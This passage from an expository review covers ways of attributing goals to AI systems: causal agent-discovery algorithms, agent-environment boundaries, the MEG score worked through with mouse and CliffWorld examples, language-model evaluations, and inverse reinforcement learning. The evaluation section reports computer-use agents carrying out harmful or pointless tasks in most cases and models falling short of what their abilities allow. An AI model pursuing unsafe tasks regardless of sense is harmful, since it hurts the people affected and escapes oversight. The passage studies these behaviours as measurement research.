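Adding hunger to the model makes cheese instrumental only for a mouse that seeks cheese to relieve its hunger. A mouse that loved the taste would keep seeking cheese even when this made no difference to its hunger, so cheese would remain its utility. A mouse that cared about both would have two utilities. All three mice get the same labels in the model that stops at cheese, but the larger model can describe an experiment that separates them, and each mouse's response determines its labels. A physiologist could then add a variable for blood sugar and find that hunger was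 instrumental too.

### Merging an actor and a critic

Many learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model a simple version in which the program acts once per trial. The action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The actor's score is the critic's estimate for the action taken. The critic's score is minus the square of the difference between that estimate and the actual reward. The graph therefore has a chain from action to state to reward, arrows from the action and the estimates to the actor's score, and arrows from the actor's score and the reward to the critic's score.

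The algorithms find two agents in this graph. The actor's decision is the action, and its goal is a high rating from the critic. The critic's decision is its estimates, and its goal is accuracy. Neither has reward as a utility. The critic responds to how actions change the state, but only if the reward depends on the state.

The coarse model keeps only the action, the state and the reward, in a chain. The algorithms now find one agent, which chooses the action to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an accurate but less detailed description of the same program.

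A numerical example shows how both can be right. Suppose going left brings a reward of 10 and going right brings 2. The critic has learned these values, and the actor goes left. The experimenter then swaps the rewards. The coarse model has no variable for the critic, so the experimenter doesn't hold the critic fixed, and it relearns the value of both actions. The actor then goes right, so in this model the policy responds to the change and aims at reward. In the detailed model, testing whether the actor responds directly to the change requires holding everything else fixed, including the critic's policy. The critic still rates left at 10, so the actor keeps going left. It now earns a reward of 2, but its own score is still 10, while the critic's score drops from 0 to −64.

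Some ways of labeling the variables are still wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that one could draw the detailed graph with the critic as the only agent and the action as a chance variable. Neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's estimates to its score, so this graph implies that the program is not trying to influence either of them. Kenton and colleagues reject the graph as mistaken because the actor would learn a different policy if its score depended differently on its action, which makes the action a decision. The two accurate models contain different variables, but the mistaken one contains the same variables as the detailed model and predicts different experimental results.

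Ånestrand's master's thesis, *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (2024), models a common variant of the actor-critic program in which the critic estimates the value of states rather than actions. Both parts learn from the gap between what happened and what the critic expected. In this model, the actor's goal is to exceed the critic's expectation by as much as possible, while the critic's goal is to bring the gap to zero. Ånestrand notes that a model with only action, state and reward also contains something that adapts towards a goal. These labels are weaker evidence than a result from the algorithms would be, because Ånestrand took them from the training rule instead of deriving them from interventions.

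### Where the agent ends

Modellers must also decide how much of the world to include in the system. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Taken alone, it does not adapt, so it is not an agent under their definition. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does adapt and is an agent.

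When a program is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, its policy is usually frozen after training and does not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. If the developers retrained the program in the changed environment, it would learn a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces. They add that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour will often need to include the process that created the agent, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

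In the forum discussion with Kenton and colleagues, Tom Everitt used the same idea to answer Ryan Carey's question about spinal reflexes. Humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. Everitt gave the same answer for an ant that fights to protect its queen. He also hoped to define "proper agents" as those that are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not.

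Many more things count as part of an agent when the variables include the process that created them. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is not an agent. But if a plumber picked it for its size, a wider pipe would have led the plumber to pick a bigger rock, so the rock and plumber together pass the test. This seems right as long as the goal is attributed to the two together, not to the rock alone. Similarly, evidence that training adapted a policy towards reward does not show that the frozen policy would pursue reward in a new situation.

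The boundary between agent and environment can also be drawn inside a program. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) discusses programs that learn to play video games from screen images. Developers commonly shrink the images before passing them to the neural network. The shrinking can count as part of the environment, which then supplies small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones and discards detail. The program runs identically either way, but the best achievable policy can differ, because a policy that receives the large images can use details that the small ones lack. If the boundary is moved so that the agent receives the game's entire memory, including its random number generator, the game is no longer random.

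In Jiang's smallest example, a learner faces two equally likely situations and has only one action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner can represent only a single number for both, and it settles on 0.5. This estimate is wrong in both situations if the agent is described as observing which one it is in. It is exactly right if merging the two is treated as part of the environment, because the agent then faces one situation with a random reward. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, although the learner earns 0.5 on average under both.

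An inferred goal can also depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Suppose a short-sighted mouse lives on a grid without ice, where the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees only a blur, always goes right and gets the cheese half the time. If its eyes count as part of the environment, no policy could do better, so the mouse behaves optimally for a cheese-seeker. If the eyes are part of the mouse, its input includes the cheese's position. The best policy would then get the cheese every time, so the mouse is far from optimal. An observer who credits a system with a goal only when it behaves optimally would say that the mouse wants cheese in the first case but not in the second. The mouse's success rate is one half in both cases. Jiang shows that, in general, the average reward of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, because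 anyone can measure it by running the policy and averaging the results.

The most useful boundary may also change over time. Gupta's *The Agent-Environment Boundary* suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. A learner driver chooses how to move the pedals and watches what the car does, but with practice comes to choose to slow down without choosing each pedal movement.

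### Which variables count as mechanisms

MacDermott and colleagues object that whether the algorithms find an agent can depend entirely on which variables the modeller calls mechanisms. Essentially the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithms find an agent in only one version. Their example is the mouse that can see the cheese. If the cheese's position is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, the mouse is not an agent. But the position also determines which movement leads to cheese, as a mechanism would. If the modeller labels it a mechanism and treats the mouse's response as a change of policy, the mouse counts as an agent.

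The repeated-trials interpretation is a partial answer. The cheese's position is an ordinary variable if the cheese moves in every trial and the mouse looks before it walks, but it is a mechanism if the cheese stays put for hundreds of trials and the mouse has to learn where it is. These are different experiments, so different results are unsurprising. But the modeller still has to choose the length of a trial. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a measure of goal-directedness in ordinary causal models, where no variable has to be labelled a mechanism.

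Ånestrand considers a rule that counts a variable as a mechanism if it stays constant or can settle at a constant value. Under this rule, a person's memory is an ordinary variable because it keeps growing, while the way the person uses memory is a policy because it barely changes. The number of agents can still vary. If one of two learners settles on a policy while the other keeps changing, the modeller can treat the unsettled learner as part of the environment and count one agent. Ånestrand concludes that finding every possible set of agents would require trying every way of dividing the variables.

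Leaving mechanisms out can also conceal what a system responds to. The recommendation software that earns reward for predicted clicks has the same ordinary graph whether or not its designers trained the prediction model on past users' clicks. Only the graph with mechanisms shows the difference. Kenton and colleagues think the researchers who proposed this software probably had a different prediction method in mind, one in which users' reactions would not affect the reward rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that reading an agent's incentives from an ordinary influence diagram is safe only if no mechanism other than a policy responds to another mechanism.

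### What observers with different variables must agree on

Two observers who watch the same experiment must report the same results for any variable they both measure. When the experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left and gives the mouse time to learn, the mouse ends up in the right-hand square in 25% of trials, whether or not an observer also records its choices. The same holds for the actor and critic. After the rewards are swapped, the action switches if the critic can relearn and stays the same if the critic is frozen. An observer who does not know about the critic could not explain this difference but would still have to report it.

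The labels differ because they summarise different sets of experiments. In a larger model, the experimenter has to hold more variables fixed and can cut off more effects. The observer who records only choice and position never tests what happens when the odds of getting cheese are the same at every position. If someone ran that test, this observer would see the mouse stop responding to the ice and would have to admit that the mouse no longer seemed to care about its position.

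Some readings of a utility label are therefore safer than others. In the smaller model, which contains choice and position, calling position a utility can mean that the mouse adapts to whatever determines its position, as long as everything outside the model stays as it is. The full model makes the same prediction. The label can also mean that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square even if this leads to nothing else. That is false for this mouse, and the smaller model cannot describe the experiment that would test it.

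To compare results, the observers must also mean the same thing by an intervention. An observer who records only position and cheese might ask for the mouse to arrive on the right nine times in ten. The experimenter could sand the ice or carry the mouse there, and either way it would get cheese in 82% of trials. But if an observer merges real cheese and filler into one variable, "fed", a request to feed the mouse could be met with either one. Only one of them would end the mouse's hunger, so two careful observers could carry out the same request and report different results.

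## Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

Another way to test a hypothesis about a system's goal is to see how well it predicts the system's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, attributes beliefs and desires to it, and works out what such an agent would do. On Dennett's view, ascribing a goal makes sense to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour. Two groups of AI researchers have turned this idea into a calculation. Both calculations produce a number, whereas Kenton and colleagues' algorithms produce a label, and neither requires experiments that change the consequences of actions.

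### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a record of behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent explanation names a goal and works out which actions serve it. For a falling stone, the device explanation is better because physics predicts the curve of its path, which "it wants to reach the ground" does not. For a neural network that plays Go, the agent explanation is better because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal, while the network's rule is a huge list of numbers. For a thermostat, neither is clearly better, since "heat when it is colder than the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

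The observer starts by assuming that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device. The observer then averages the probability of the observed actions over all the agent hypotheses to get *A*, and over all the device hypotheses to get *V*. The probability that the system is an agent, given those actions, is *A*/(*A* + *V*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. Under the device hypotheses, its next move depends only on its last move and the contents of the square in front of it. In the table, misfit is minus the natural logarithm of the average probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

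| Path of the triangle | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| starts towards one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
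| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

Whether the triangle that changes course looks like an agent or a device depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. The misfit is 30.3 for agents that may switch goals along the way. For agents that keep one goal throughout, it is 92.1, and the same path looks like a device's. The result also depends on the choice of inputs. A device that could sense the direction of a balloon might go straight to it by a very simple rule, and the agent explanation could then lose its advantage. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, calling the probability subjective and saying that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

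### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues score one supposed goal at a time, by how much better it predicts behaviour than random choice does. In their main example, the mouse can see the cheese, the grid has no ice, and the cheese is on the left as often as on the right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

A utility function predicts nothing until the observer also assumes how well the mouse pursues it. If the observer assumed perfect pursuit, a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each one they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible, which they call a maximum entropy policy. The prediction then assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. When there is only one decision, these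 policies have the form

π(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β · E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where *s* is what the mouse sees, E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of action *d* in that situation, and the sum runs over all available actions *d*′. The number β measures how strongly utility guides the choice. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the policy settles on the best action. With a negative β it favours the worst.

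The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log *m*(*D* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, *m* ranges over the maximum entropy policies, *n* is the number of options at decision *D*, and the sum runs over all the decisions. E averages over the situations the system meets and the actions it takes in them. Put simply, the score is the accuracy of the best-fitting goal-based prediction minus the accuracy of random guessing.

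For the mouse, let cheese be worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 that the mouse will approach the cheese. The average log probability of what the mouse does is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log probability is 0 and its score is 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

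These numbers measure how strongly the mouse's behaviour supports a policy over random choice. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, its record is about 47 times more probable under the 80% policy than under random choice. (The score is 0.1927 to four decimal places, and exp(20 × 0.1927) is about 47.) If it goes to the cheese all 20 times, its record is about a million times more probable under a policy that never misses than under random choice.

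MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. First, multiplying all the utilities by a constant or adding a constant to them does not change it. This would not hold if β were fixed at 1, because the log probability for the perfect mouse would then be −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1 but −0.018 with +2 and −2, although both pairs describe the same preference. Second, the score ranges from zero, for a random policy, to a maximum, for a policy that is the only best or the only worst one. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative for such a mouse, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. Third, the score is zero for any outcome that the system's decisions cannot affect.

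The mouse's MEG score does not depend on whether the modeller labels the cheese's position a mechanism, unlike the output of Kenton and colleagues' algorithms. But MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only under the conditions that actually hold, so a goal that happens to predict well under those conditions scores as highly as the real one.

### The same mouse with different target variables

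An observer often suspects that a system cares about some variable without knowing what the system wants from it. For this case, MacDermott and colleagues define MEG towards a set of target variables as the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect only three utility functions to try: one that ranks getting the cheese above not getting it, one that ranks it below and one that ranks the two equally.

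Suppose the target is the mouse's final position instead. A utility function that depends only on position assigns the right-hand square the same utility whether or not the cheese is there, so it can predict only a fixed probability *r* of going right. The 80% mouse goes right in half of all trials (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), so the average log probability is 0.5 log *r* + 0.5 log(1 − *r*). This is highest when *r* is one half, which is the same as random guessing, so the mouse's score for position is 0. The same calculation gives 0 for the perfect mouse. The table adds a third mouse that always goes right.

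| Target variables | Approaches cheese 80% of the time | Always approaches cheese | Always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheese obtained | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 |
| mouse's position | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| mouse's position and cheese's position | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| cheese's position | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores of zero for position depend on how often the cheese is on each side. If it were on the right in 90% of trials, the perfect mouse would go right 90% of the time and score 0.37 towards position, while the 80% mouse would score 0.12. If the cheese were always on the right, each mouse would score the same towards position as towards cheese.

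MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, given a rich enough class of utility functions. On this grid, that holds only if the target also includes what the mouse sees, which is the cheese's position. Without ice, the mouse's movement is the same as its final position, and the table shows that the perfect mouse scores 0 towards that alone. It scores 0.69 when the target includes the cheese's position too, because a utility function can then reward going left when the cheese is on the left and going right when it is on the right. Every fixed rule scores 0.69 with that target, including "always go right" and "always run away". MacDermott and colleagues similarly note that the goal-directedness of a program that takes instructions shows fully only when the target includes the instruction. They also say that scoring a language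 model towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

The score also depends on how the observer counts actions. Suppose an observer records going right with the left paw first and going right with the right paw first as two different actions. There are now three options, so random guessing has a log probability of log ⅓ = −1.10. When the cheese is on the left, the goal predicts the perfect mouse's action with certainty. When it is on the right, either paw serves the goal equally well, so each of the two actions gets probability one half. The average log probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × log ½ = −0.35, and the perfect mouse's score rises from 0.69 to 0.75. The 80% mouse's score rises from 0.19 to 0.21. Dividing by the highest possible score does not remove the effect, since the perfect mouse falls from 100% of the maximum to 68%. These scores change even though the mice behave as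 before. Whether one way of recording their actions is better is a separate question.

### When a mediator scores as high as the goal

Some variables lie on the causal path between an agent's decisions and the outcome *T* that it cares about. Such a mediator *S* screens off *T* from the decisions if, once *S* is known, learning the decisions gives no further information about *T*. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in this case, MEG towards *S* is at least as high as MEG towards *T*.

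The proof turns any utility function of *T* into one of *S*. Each value of *S* gets the average utility of the outcomes that follow it:

*U*<sub>S</sub>(*s*) = Σ P(*t* | *s*) *U*<sub>T</sub>(*t*).

Because of the screening off, the probabilities P(*t* | *s*) do not depend on the policy. Each policy therefore has the same expected utility under both functions, and both lead to the same maximum entropy policies. Every prediction available with *T* as the target is also available with *S*, so the best prediction with *S* is at least as good as the best with *T*.

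On the icy grid, the mouse chooses without seeing the cheese, so its choice and the cheese are independent once its position is known. A mouse that always aims right scores 0.69 towards both cheese and position. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms could separate these two goals by having the experimenter hand out cheese with a fixed probability at every position. MEG cannot separate them using only behaviour on the original grid. It also cannot separate getting cheese from ending hunger. If hunger ends with probability 0.9 when the mouse gets cheese and 0.1 when it doesn't, a utility function that rewards the end of hunger values cheese at 0.9 and no cheese at 0.1. These values differ from the cheese goal's +1 and −1 only by a scale factor and a constant, so the two goals score equally.

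When the mouse can see the cheese, its position alone does not screen off its decision from whether it gets the cheese. In trials where the mouse ends up on the right, whether it gets the cheese depends on where the cheese was, which the mouse has already responded to. So a mouse can score 0.19 towards cheese and 0 towards position without contradicting the theorem. It sometimes wants to be on the right and sometimes on the left.

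MacDermott and colleagues call a mediator that screens off the real goal a pseudo-terminal goal, because the agent behaves as if it wants the mediator for its own sake. They consider this useful in practice, since a system directed at next week's state of the world must also appear directed at tomorrow's, so an observer need not wait for the distant outcome.

The theorem also makes it harder to identify the true goal by its score. A detailed variable screens off every coarser version of itself, so adding detail to a target can never lower the score. An observer who always preferred the highest-scoring target would therefore move towards finer descriptions and eventually choose the system's complete record of observations and actions. Any fixed rule has the maximum score for that target.

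### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for programs in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The task is to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries the program one square further up than its chosen move would. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

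Each program received two scores. The first used the environment's reward as the supposed goal. The second used the utility function over squares that best predicted the program's moves, found with a small neural network. The scores are much higher than the mouse's because evidence adds up over many moves.

In the first experiment, the program made the best move except for a fraction ε of the time, when it moved at random.

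| Fraction of random moves (ε) | Score towards the reward | Score towards the best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the moves become more random, as they should. But even with 10% random moves, the reward that defined the program's best moves scores only 2.4, against 26.1 for the function that the network found. This is probably due to how MEG models errors. Maximum entropy policies make a mistake less often the more it reduces their reward, whereas this program is as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. Its falls lower its average reward, so the policy that matches this average has a low β and predicts nearly random moves everywhere. A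 system can therefore score low for a goal it pursues if its mistakes differ from the kind MEG assumes.

In the second experiment, the programs always made the best move, and the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four squares.

| Goal squares | Score towards the reward | Score towards the best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
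| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score towards the reward drops by about half as the goal grows, although it rises a little at the last step. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when many policies do well on a goal, doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The other score stays high because the program heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better. With four goal squares, an observer who searched for the best-fitting goal would conclude that the program cared about a few of them, when its reward was the same in all four. (With one goal square, the searched score is below the score for the reward because the search can stop before it finds the best function. It guarantees only a lower bound.)

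### No cheese, a black hole and a wide win

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. As part of that argument, they test the definition with awkward cases. MEG gives a definite number in each case, so we can check how much the cases undermine the definition.

Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese on a grid that contains none. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the only maximum entropy policy is the random one, and MEG is 0 for any mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. In a footnote, they acknowledge the zero but reply that it is also the highest score possible on that grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. That is correct, but the equal scores mean only that the grid provides no evidence either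 way. A mouse that desperately wants cheese still scores 0 there, so the zero doesn't show indifference. The score falls smoothly to zero as cheese becomes rarer. If visible cheese appears in one trial out of ten and the mouse approaches it 80% of the time, the score is 0.019, a tenth of the usual 0.19, whatever the mouse does in the other trials.

Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero when decisions have no causal influence on the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this theorem covers the black hole case, because a modeller could say that left and right lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. MEG is 0 under either description, because it depends on expected utilities, which are equal. The modeller's choice matters if the target distinguishes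 the two routes. A mouse that always goes right scores 0 for the target "falls into the hole" but 0.69 for "falls in from the right". This supports Rajcic and Søgaard's point that the result depends on the modeller's ontology, meaning the things and distinctions that a model includes.

Their objection about grain is harder to answer. They ask how a measure could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. Suppose a player has three styles, which lead reliably to a loss, a narrow win or a wide win. Random guessing gives each style a log probability of −1.10. The goal of winning predicts an even split between the two winning styles, while the goal of a wide win favours the third style and treats the other two alike.

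| Player's results | Score towards winning | Score towards a wide win |
|---|---|---|
| always a wide win | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| half narrow wins, half wide wins | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| always a narrow win | 0.41 | 0.41 |

MEG separates the first two players clearly, so it can distinguish goals of different grain when the player can achieve one without the other. Against an opponent so weak that every win is wide, only two results are possible, and a player who always wins scores 0.69 towards both goals. The first player's 1.10 does not prove that the margin mattered to that player. A player who cared only about winning, but used the third style out of habit, would still score higher towards the finer goal. The last score in the table arises because MEG does not distinguish pursuing wide wins from avoiding them, and a player who never wins widely appears to avoid them. The signed version would give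 −0.41.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that can react to each other, and argue that calculating what each should do quickly becomes intractable. An observer can still score one mouse by treating the other's actual policy as part of the environment, but the score would apply only while the other mouse kept to that policy.

### Tests of language models

MEG combines how hard a system tries with how able it is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

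GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the model's abilities − random performance).

The mouse that gets the cheese in 80% of trials shows how GD and MEG differ. Random choice would get it in 50%. If the mouse's nose identifies the right side only 80% of the time, the mouse can't do any better, and GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its nose is always right, GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. MEG is 0.19 in both cases, as long as the observer describes the mouse's input as the cheese's true position.

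Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, now several generations old, in March and April 2025. The models stacked simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To find out how well a model could do, the researchers first asked it to estimate only a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

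Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they stayed well below what it could have achieved.

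In these tests the experimenter supplies the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues say they measure directedness towards that goal and not towards others, such as one the model acquired in training. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it could be pursuing brevity very effectively when it stops measuring early. The result also depends on the choice of subtasks, because a model may use its abilities fully when a task is broken down one way but not another.

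*Just Do It!?* (2025) tests AI agents that operate computers for the opposite fault: pursuing a task whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. The models showed this tendency in 80.8% of cases on average. Two small models carried out the harmful or pointless task only about a fifth of the time, but this was due to limited ability rather than better judgement. Counting only completed actions would therefore have made them seem more cautious than they were.

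More recent work also considers goals that nobody assigned. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in a matching grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

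An observer who recorded only progress towards the goal square could not detect this preference, because both routes are equally good for reaching it. The variables would also have to include the key. If we treat each run as a single choice between the routes, MEG would be 0 towards the goal square and about 0.06 towards picking up the key.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a second network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the reconstruction is rough, and over all moves the real grid explained the model's behaviour better. The researchers attribute this partly to reducing a blurred map to a single location for the model and one for the goal.

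*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) examines how consistently models pursue goals over time, using a task in which participants could abandon their current goal for a better offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, which was too few switches to calculate how much better an offer had to be before it would switch. Such persistence could look strongly goal-directed towards the current goal but weakly goal-directed towards the best overall result.

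Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They split a model's error into bias, the part that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

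That conclusion also depends on what the researchers measured. Hägele and colleagues say that bias is defined only relative to a target, so for open-ended safety questions without a single right answer, they could report only how much the answers varied. An agent pursuing a goal can also show high variance when something unrecorded changes between attempts. If an observer took the right-hand square as the target and did not record where the cheese was, the perfect cheese-seeking mouse would have the same bias and variance as a mouse that chose by coin flip. This is less of a worry for the multiple-choice and coding tasks, where the researchers repeated the same question many times and knew the right answer.

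### What a low score means

MacDermott and colleagues list the choice of variables among the limitations of MEG. The score can be misleadingly low if a policy is strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure. Using a variable with two values instead of many can also change the score. They therefore recommend reading MEG as a measure of the evidence a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness, and say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

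On this reading, the mouse's scores of 0.69 towards cheese and 0 towards position do not conflict. An observer who records only the mouse's position has no evidence of a goal that the other observer can see in every trial. The evidence for the goal depends on which variables are recorded, but this gives no reason to think that the goal itself does.

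## Different goals that fit the same behaviour

Observers can disagree about a system's goal because several goals fit the evidence or because they describe the system with different variables, and the two reasons are easy to confuse. Suppose the cheese is always in the right-hand square and the mouse always goes there. An observer who records both the mouse's position and whether it gets the cheese can't tell whether its goal is to be on the right or to get the cheese. This is underdetermination, in which several goals stated in the same set of variables fit all the evidence equally well. Now suppose that one observer records only the mouse's position and another records only whether it gets the cheese. The first will say that the mouse wants to be on the right, and the second that it wants cheese. Each has a clear answer, but they disagree because they recorded different variables.

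When several goals fit the same behaviour, more data or a better experiment may show which one the agent has. But if a rival goal depends on a variable missing from the observers' description, they cannot state that hypothesis until they add the variable, however many experiments they run.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from rewards, while in inverse reinforcement learning an observer sees the policy and tries to work out the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the costs it was minimising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

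Their setting has a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much as the same reward now. If *R* lists the reward for each state, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> *R* ≥ 0.

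Here P<sub>π</sub> and P<sub>a</sub> are tables of the probabilities of moving between states, under the policy and under action *a*, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> *R* gives the total discounted reward for following the policy from each state. The condition therefore requires that an agent never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

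If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good and the left-hand side is zero for each of them, so the condition always holds. Many other rewards fit too. When a mouse on a grid without ice always goes right, the condition only requires that the right-hand square be worth at least as much as the left. The right and left squares could be worth 1 and 0, 5 and 4, or 0 and 0.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. According to Amin and Singh (2016) in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method also penalises large rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states. The method produces a single answer, but that answer depends partly on which kinds of reward the researcher prefers.

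### What further environments reveal

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguities about an agent's reward that experiments can remove from those that no experiment can. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. They regard this difference as harmless, like counting money in dollars or cents. Experiments also can't rule out a reward of zero in every state, because it fits any behaviour, so they require a method to find the right reward only when the agent cares about something.

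Other ambiguities disappear when the environment changes. In one of their examples, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square *y* that lies on one of the shortest paths. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent prefers *y* if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4. This shows that the agent values *y* and gives some idea of how much.

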